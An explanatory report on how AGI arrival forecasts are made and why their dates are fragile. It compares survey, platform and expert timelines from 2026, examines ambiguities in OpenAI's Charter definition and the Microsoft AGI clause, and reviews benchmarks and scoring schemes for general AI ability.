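# Forecasting AGI by the mid-2030s: why the dates are fragile and how changing definitions weaken strategies built on them

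## What an AGI forecast says, and the dates now on offer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Researchers, companies and forecasters define it differently, so each forecast of its arrival comes with its own definition.

A timeline forecast gives the date by which someone expects a named AI milestone to be reached, or the probability that it will be reached by each date. Around 2020, most published estimates for AGI were near the middle of the century. Many are now in the early to mid-2030s, and some are before 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American policy institute RAND, describes this shift. Companies and governments base plans on these dates.

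### Median, spread and calibration

A complete forecast is a curve that gives, for each year, the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The curve can only rise or stay level over time. The median is the year in which it reaches 50%. A forecaster with a median of 2040 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by 2040 as to arrive later or never. Newspapers often report this as "AGI will come in 2040", which is a stronger claim.

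The spread is the number of years over which the curve climbs. Forecasters often express it by the years at which they reach 25% and 75%, since half of their probability lies between the two. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who both have a median of 2040:

| Probability of AGI by the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 10% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
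| Ben | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Ana and Ben have the same median date for AGI but different forecasts, and an official who asked only for the median would miss the difference. Ana gives AGI a one in ten chance of arriving by 2035, while Ben gives it two in five. Ana is nearly certain of AGI by 2050, but Ben keeps a quarter of his probability for dates after 2070 or for never. Ben is less sure than Ana, so he gives more probability to both an early and a late arrival.

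Real forecasts tend to look more like Ben's. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle half of his probability therefore covers 18 years. These dates are only for when AI will be able to do the jobs. He gives only even odds that AI will actually be doing half of them within ten years of being able to do 90%.

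A group's median also hides disagreement among its members. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked its expert panel in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published on the site of AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, argues against reporting medians alone. For an earlier wave of answers, with questions about tasks and about occupations pooled, it proposes a 55-year range, with a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

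Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred questions and about seventy of the events occur, she is well calibrated at that level. If she gives a 65% chance that AGI will arrive by a certain year and it doesn't, that alone doesn't make her forecast wrong, because it left a 35% chance of that outcome. Judging her calibration takes many settled questions, preferably similar ones, and there are none for AGI.

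### Where the dates come from

Published dates come from expert surveys, forecasting platforms, quantitative models and statements by company leaders. Surveys summarise the years or probabilities that researchers give. These researchers know the technology, but that does not make them good forecasters. Platforms such as Metaculus pool users' predictions and score them once a question closes, so every question needs written conditions that a judge can apply. Those conditions are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes platform dates earlier.

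A quantitative model extends a measurable trend, such as the computing power used in training or the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, until it crosses a threshold the modeller has chosen to represent the milestone. The choice of threshold can decide the result. Company leaders see systems before the public does, but they seldom publish a forecasting method, and their companies' investments depend on the same expectations. Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This is a reason to give changes in his tone less weight than a change in a scored prediction, though it does not make his estimate insincere.

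### The forecasts at the end of 2026

AI Impacts published the fourth wave of its survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, gives the main results. The group invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. AI Impacts suspects that the sample underrepresents the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

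The Forecasting Research Institute puts monthly questions to a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group. In June 2026, the institute published the panel's AGI dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, alongside those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Metaculus dates below come from the platform's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026.

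The modellers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give their current dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The newest figure for Shane Legg, the other Google DeepMind co-founder in the table, comes from a report in the business magazine Inc. Russia. He explained his target in an earlier interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy represents the sceptics, with a remark that Sarma and colleagues cite.

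| Who | When issued | Target named | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey, in Portfolio | September 2026, from answers of December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' survey, in Portfolio | September 2026, from answers of December 2024 | Full automation of labour: machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
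| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | June 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | The expert panel's target | Median 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | A system that meets the easier of two sets of conditions | August 2028 |
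| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | A system that meets a harder set, robotics included | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Shane Legg, in Inc. Russia | November 2026 | AGI; in his earlier interview "minimal AGI", the mental tasks that most people typically perform | 65% by 2028 |
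| Demis Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI, as human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Andrej Karpathy, in Sarma and colleagues | Late 2025 | AGI | "A decade away", so about 2035 |

The last column mixes different kinds of numbers. Legg gives a 65% chance by 2028, which he raised from 50% after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics. A 65% chance by 2028 implies a median somewhat earlier. Hassabis gives a range without a probability. The institute's 2050 is a median that assumes the milestone arrives before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, so its answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the median without that assumption would be later than 2050.

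The panel's question is also about what most panelists will agree on, and an expert's guess about her colleagues can differ from her own view of AI. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first published the answer to another question of this kind, about the state of AI in 2030, as an ordinary probability, then restored the original wording after readers objected.

The forecasts also differ in age. AI Impacts' figures are among the most recently published in the table, but they rest on its oldest answers, which will be nearly two years old by December 2026. Opinion moved a good deal in that time. In December 2025 Hassabis still thought that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was speaking of a date around 2030, and by that October he was speaking of 2028 or 2029. Some of the gap between the surveyed researchers and the company leaders may therefore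 exist because the researchers answered earlier. A survey taken today might well give an earlier year than 2042, though how much earlier is unknown.

### Why the early to mid-2030s keep turning up

Several forecasts fall between 2031 and 2035, but they are for different milestones. Metaculus users give October 2032 for a system that meets a fixed list of conditions. Alexander gives 2034 for AI that can do most knowledge work. Legg expects "full AGI", which would include rare feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, or 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI comes in 2028. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put AI far beyond human intelligence in July 2034, as @IT reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). In April, the project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Karpathy's estimate of a decade runs to 2035.

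A forecast date depends on how demanding the target is and how fast the forecaster expects progress, so someone who expects rapid progress towards a very hard target may name the same year as someone who expects slow progress towards a modest one. Legg and Karpathy are close to this case. They could both forecast AGI in 2034 and still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2029.

The median of the eleven forecasts in the table is October 2032, with the company leaders and the coding forecasts on one side and the surveyed experts on the other. A different choice of rows would move the median, so it can't serve as an estimate. But it shows how someone who wants a single date from a divided field can settle on the early 2030s, even though few forecasts fall there.

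Forecasts also converge because they share evidence. Alexander bases his dates partly on the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the same measurements the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. If the measurements are misleading, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

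### Earlier dates, and no track record

Sarma and colleagues found that estimates had moved earlier under every method they reviewed. AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. On Metaculus, the median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the platform's 2020 figure as 2062, which would make the fall about 29 years rather than 37.) The best-known model based on computing power had a median around 2050 when Ajeya Cotra published it in 2020, and analysts who later updated it with newer trends got results around 2030.

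The RAND text reviews existing forecasts without adding data. Language models drafted most of it, and RAND researchers then revised and checked it. Its most useful judgement concerns robustness, meaning how consistent and independent the signals are. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of the movement towards earlier dates as high and that of any specific date as low, because no method has a track record of predicting AGI. Metaculus has been well calibrated on resolved questions, but most of those were short-term and precisely worded, and nobody knows whether it would be as well calibrated on an unprecedented event that may be decades away. In a tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

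The agreement on direction also deserves less weight. Sarma and colleagues treat the methods as independent when they say that a shift in all of them strengthens the signal. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead many of them to make the same errors. Survey respondents, platform users and modellers have all seen the same AI models released. Their revisions are good evidence that progress surprised people, but weaker evidence for the new dates.

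An older analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, gives another reason for caution. Although the sample was small, forecasters tended to place the goal about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but too far off to be proved wrong soon. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

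If forecasters always placed AGI a fixed number of years ahead, the predicted year would move one year later every year. In recent forecasts it has moved earlier instead. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey placed HLMI 45 years ahead in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, which takes the survey from well outside Armstrong and Sotala's band to the middle of it. The forecast on the harder Metaculus question has dropped from above the band to below it, from about fifty years to six or seven, and Hassabis now speaks of two to three years. The old habit therefore does not explain the newest dates, which are near enough that the people who gave them could be shown to be wrong. We will know whether these dates are any more accurate only when some of them arrive.

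Even then, scoring a forecast requires people to agree on whether the event has happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI for all of them as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about the profession, but its respondents disagreed about whether AGI already exists even though they had the same definition and were looking at the same systems.

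## The OpenAI Charter definition and what it leaves open

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the same weakness as the one in the Cybernews poll, because people can accept it and still disagree about whether a given system meets it. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same words in a copy of the page from March 2019.

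OpenAI has tied commitments to this definition. In the Charter, it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and for several years its contract with Microsoft attached legal consequences to the arrival of AGI. For such commitments to work, someone has to decide when AGI exists, and the eleven-word definition leaves much to that person's judgment.

### "Highly autonomous systems"

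Autonomy comes in degrees. A chatbot that translates a contract for a human translator to correct has very little. An AI agent, a system that works through many steps with software tools, can take a written brief and return a finished file hours later, but a person still chooses the job, writes the brief and decides whether the file is good enough. If "highly autonomous" refers only to carrying out the work, such an agent may qualify. It probably doesn't if the system must also find out what the client wants, keep a project going for months and notice when the plan has stopped making sense.

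The plural "systems" is ambiguous too. It could mean that one system does most kinds of work, or that a collection of specialised systems does so together. The collection would probably come sooner, because developers could build and tune each part separately, but many people would hesitate to call it general. Today's agents are hard to classify as one or the other, because they often pass part of a job to another model, such as one that makes video.

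### "Outperform humans"

The Charter doesn't specify which humans AI must outperform. The average adult can't draft a will or check the load on a bridge, so AI could beat the average adult at most legal and engineering work and still be worse than every practising lawyer and engineer. An employer would compare it with the person she would otherwise hire. METR's *AGI*, a short overview of definitions, uses a definition that requires work "at an expert level".

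The Charter's definition also doesn't mention cost. Suppose a lawyer writes a report in four hours for $600, and an AI system writes a slightly worse one in ten minutes for $5. Many clients would buy the AI's report even though the lawyer's is better. If the AI's report were better but cost $2,000, the system would outperform her on quality, but few clients would buy its report. High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in AI Impacts' survey, avoids this ambiguity by requiring machines to be both better and cheaper.

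"Outperform" also describes ability, so it seems to apply even where nobody uses the system. If courts barred AI from pleading cases, it could still be better at pleading them than human lawyers. On this reading, AGI could exist for years before it had much effect on employment statistics.

### "Most economically valuable work"

Imagine an economy of 100 workers. Forty work at desks and earn $100,000 each, and sixty do manual work and earn $50,000 each. An AI system outperforms people at all of the desk work and none of the manual work.

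The system covers 40% of the economy by number of workers, which isn't most of it, but 57% by wages, because desk workers earn $4 million of the $7 million total. If everyone works the same hours, counting hours also gives 40%. Counting tasks could give almost any answer, because the result depends on how finely someone divides each job. With thirty tasks listed for the desk jobs and ten for the manual jobs, the system would cover 75%.

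AI can change wages, which may seem the natural measure of economic value. Once machines do desk work well, its price is likely to fall. If the price halves and the amount of work stays the same, desk work is worth $2 million out of $5 million, or 40%, so the system no longer qualifies as AGI even though it can still do everything it did before.

| Price of desk work | Amount of desk work | Value of desk work | Share of all work by value |
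|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | $4 million | 57% |
| Down 25% | Unchanged | $3 million | 50% |
| Down 50% | Unchanged | $2 million | 40% |
| Down 50% | Up 50% | $3 million | 50% |
| Down 50% | Doubled | $4 million | 57% |

Manual work stays at $3 million throughout, so desk work keeps its majority only while its price times quantity stays above three quarters of its starting value. A price cut of more than 25% ends the majority unless people buy more desk work in response. At half the price, they would have to buy over 50% more.

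Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work, offers some evidence of how buyers respond. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. These figures imply that total spending rose by about 65%, so this kind of work gained value although its price fell. But postings fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation, according to the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025.

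Huxiu's explanation is that clients now do many small jobs themselves with a chatbot. A product description, for example, still gets written, but nobody earns a fee for it, so any count based on pay misses it. Demand is also moving to other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

One remedy is to fix the year the weights come from, as statisticians do when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. If the weights are wages from before the price cut, desk work in the imaginary economy stays at 57% whatever happens later. But the weights will go out of date as people move into work that AI does badly, so a system that can do most of the paid work of 2018 may be unable to do most of the paid work of 2035.

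The Charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, but METR's version does, asking for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work, including complex projects that last months. In the imaginary economy, this restriction would raise the system's share from 57% to 100% without any change in what it can do. A forecaster who counts manual work has to forecast robotics as well, where there has been some progress. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems built for the purpose. Controlling a robot in simulation is still far from doing a physical job such as plumbing.

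### Two measurements of paid work

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how much paid work AI can do. Each built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test built by researchers at OpenAI, the company that wrote the definition. Using national statistics, they chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output, and within these, 44 mainly digital occupations with high total pay, which together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager must prepare a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's result with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared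 a tie.

The team counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. An occupation can therefore be up to 40% non-digital and still contribute all of its wages to the $3 trillion, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do $3 trillion worth of work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them finished jobs bought from Upwork freelancers. The paper comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The median price of the original work was $200 and the mean $632.60. One project asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The agent receives the brief and the files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client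 would accept its result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
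| Question for the judges | Which result is better, or are they equal? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's result as at least as good? |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score in November 2026 | – | 41.3% |

By October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues had reported that AI was close to matching experts on GDPval, and Mazeika and colleagues had reported that it failed at almost everything on the Remote Labor Index. The gap remained in February 2026. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 74% on GDPval and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

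Freelance scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, because judges had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.) *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a 2026 Dutch news article from Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November. The runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, had 21.3%.

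GDPval's 74% predates all of these models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on the same tasks, but in its version an AI judge ranks the models against one another, so the results don't show how they compare with people.

If "most" means more than half, AI had passed that threshold on GDPval by February 2026 but was still below it on the Remote Labor Index in November.

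### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suits language models. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that judges could view or hear in a web browser, so they left out work such as back-end programming, and the remaining projects leaned towards design and media. AI systems did this work badly in 2025. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI results and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of the eight minutes the client had requested, and in some sets of drawings a house looked different from one view to the next.

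Brand and Burnham also offer the length of the freelance projects as an explanation, but the Center for AI Safety's later results make this less likely. When the Center grouped projects by how long they had taken a person, newer models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, and perhaps slightly better. A model can take minutes to make digital art that takes a person many hours, but it may fail at a short job such as transcribing a piece of music.

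Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* proposes another explanation, that GDPval has detailed instructions while freelance briefs are vague. This is hard to reconcile with the checks Mazeika and colleagues made to ensure that each project's brief and files contained enough information to finish the job. Brand and Burnham classify both benchmarks as giving the AI everything it needs and nothing more.

Some of the rise in the freelance scores, from 2.5% to 41.3%, comes from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and had added a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. The models also matter a great deal. Under the July conditions GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored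 15.8%, although Fable 5 had three times the budget because it costs more to run.

That budget was up to $150 per project, three quarters of the median price of the freelancers' work. This is a large saving on an expensive commission, but an agent that spent the full budget on a $100 logo would cost more than the designer, and the project would still count towards the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues track costs with a separate measure, which credits an AI only if it does the job more cheaply.

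The choice between counting tasks and counting money also affects the results. In the first round of freelance tests, published in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, but Sonnet's projects were worth about 50% more than Grok's. Results can also depend on whether "outperform" includes equalling a person. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it has a majority with or without the ties. The standard GPT-5.2 on its highest setting had 50% wins and 21% ties, so whether it outperforms people on "most" tasks depends on whether ties count.

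Neither benchmark comes close to covering the whole economy. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data used to build it. Both benchmarks leave out manual labour and tasks that require questioning a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI scored very high, office workers would spend more of their day delegating and checking, but that such scores alone would not show that AI could take over their jobs entirely.

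### What the definition gets right

Despite these gaps, the Charter definition has advantages. It names an outcome that matters outside computer science. The share of paid work that machines do better than people bears directly on whether citizens will keep their incomes, which a government can't tell from a mathematics score. The definition also avoids disputes about whether a machine is conscious or "really" understands, since a system meets it by doing the work.

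The definition can also be checked, in principle, by giving the same job to a person and a machine and asking a third party which result is better. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show that this is feasible on a small scale. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that such tests give earlier warning than economic statistics, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread after their invention. But testing is expensive, and AI can't yet take over the judging. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. The automated judge missed faults visible only to someone who opened the files in the right software.

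The shifting economy is a less serious problem if AI is general enough. Mazeika and colleagues contrast AI with the pocket calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people moved to. They expect that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without being narrowly fitted to it, would have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible for a system that can do everything, but less so for one that can do 51%, because the skills it lacks may be the ones the new jobs require.

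The ambiguities matter only for systems of intermediate ability. No AI system of 2018 met the definition on any reading, and a system that did every job better and more cheaply than people would meet it on all of them. Whether the systems in between count as AGI depends on the reading, and that period could last many years.

A forecaster can remove much of the ambiguity by specifying what the definition leaves open. She might ask when AI will be able to do work that accounted for more than half of American wages in 2025, at lower cost and at least as well as the professional a firm would hire. People could still disagree about how much supervision AI can need and still count as "able to do" the work. Another forecaster could exclude manual work and arrive at an earlier date, and both could fairly say they had used OpenAI's definition.

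### The definition in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a workable definition of AGI more than most, because money depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay.

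In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test, under which AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the Charter's wording and notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

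Profit is easier to count than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something else. If three companies had equally capable systems, competition might push prices so low that none of them earned $100 billion. A company could also reach that sum with a popular product that did only a small part of human work. The reported test also still required judgement, because it depended on whether the systems were able to generate the profits, and the two companies could have disagreed about that before the money came in.

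A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would still have had to interpret the contract's definition of AGI, which the two companies said in February 2026 was unchanged.

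Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the technology site The Verge both read it as the end of the AGI clause.

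The companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI gained the right to offer its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The new deal therefore doesn't prove that they gave up on defining AGI, but its payments now depend on calendar years and a sum of money, which their accountants can check without an expert panel.

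## Ability as a continuum, and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

The Charter definition treats AGI as a threshold that a system has either passed or not. On the continuum view, versions of which Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published, AI ability grows by degrees along several dimensions, and AGI is a region or a chosen point on that scale. If this view is right, forecasters have to say which point they mean before giving a date, and two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether AGI has arrived, as happened publicly in September 2026.

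### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine earlier definitions and then proposed a scale modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. All eight authors, including Shane Legg, worked at Google DeepMind. The scale separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. For example, a chess program can have superhuman performance but almost no generality.

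| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

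A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 out of 100 people in the comparison group. From level 2 up, that group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate adults. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and be able to learn new ones, but it doesn't have to be in use.

The scale has room for definitions that otherwise conflict. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place that view at Emerging, Legg's own definition at Competent, and the Charter's at Virtuoso. So in 2023 AGI had already arrived under the first definition but was three levels away under the Charter's.

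The levels are not evenly spaced. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile (Expert) is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median. The 99th percentile (Virtuoso) is a further 1.0 up, and the best of a million practitioners, taken here as Superhuman, a further 2.4. A system that improved steadily on this scale would take more than twice as long to get from Virtuoso to Superhuman as from Expert to Virtuoso.

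Morris and colleagues also had no agreed set of tasks for assigning a system to a level. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in May 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

According to its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Its earlier essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already described the first AGI as a point on "the continuum of intelligence".

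While OpenAI expected a sudden jump in ability, it treated weak models with great caution and at first held back GPT-2. After it came to see ability as a continuum, it adopted a policy of releasing each model and learning from its use before building the next. The policy suits a company that sells access to its models, but it also follows from the continuum view, because experience with one system is useful preparation for the next if the two are similar.

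### A score for general ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results and that shaped most modern intelligence tests.

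| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, an examiner can mention an address and ask for it later in the day, or show a film and ask about the plot afterwards. Neither model had any appreciable ability to store memories. Both also scored zero out of four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

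GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, about two and a half years later. If scores kept rising at that rate, they would reach 100% in early 2029. But the memory storage score stayed at zero, so extending its trend gives no date.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have published scores for newer models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures from their 2025 table. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score of 57% is probably a poor guide to what the best current models would score.

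The method has limits, several of which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The example tasks are in English. A score of 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is a stricter standard than a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short of it too. The equal weights are a choice, but they matter far less than the decision to add the ten scores together. Doubling the weight of any single ability would put GPT-5 between 52% and 61%.

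### The average and the weakest ability

GPT-5's scores are an example of jagged ability, where a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. The scores below are invented examples of a very jagged system and an even one.

| Ability | Jagged system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 | 70 |
| Writing | 100 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 70 |
| Reasoning | 90 | 70 |
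| Memory of past work | 10 | 70 |
| Average | 80 | 70 |
| Weakest ability | 10 | 70 |

If the pass mark for AGI is 60, an examiner who averages the abilities will call the jagged system AGI and rank it above the even one, while an examiner who goes by the weakest ability will rank it below the even one and say it is nowhere near AGI. The jagged system has already passed the first examiner's test, and it will pass the second's in five years if its memory improves by ten points a year.

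The better rule depends on whether other abilities, or other people, can make up for the weak one. A client with a hundred unrelated questions would do better with the jagged system. If she wants help with a three-month project, she may prefer the even one, because the jagged system will keep forgetting what she decided in the first week. Its poor memory would matter less if she wrote her decisions down and gave it the notes every morning.

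Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calculates how much the averaging rule matters for real models. He uses a family of averages that raise each score to an adjustable power p, average the results and take the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the limit only the weakest ability counts. He applies these averages to the scores from *A Definition of AGI*, taking GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%.

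| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure: the average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

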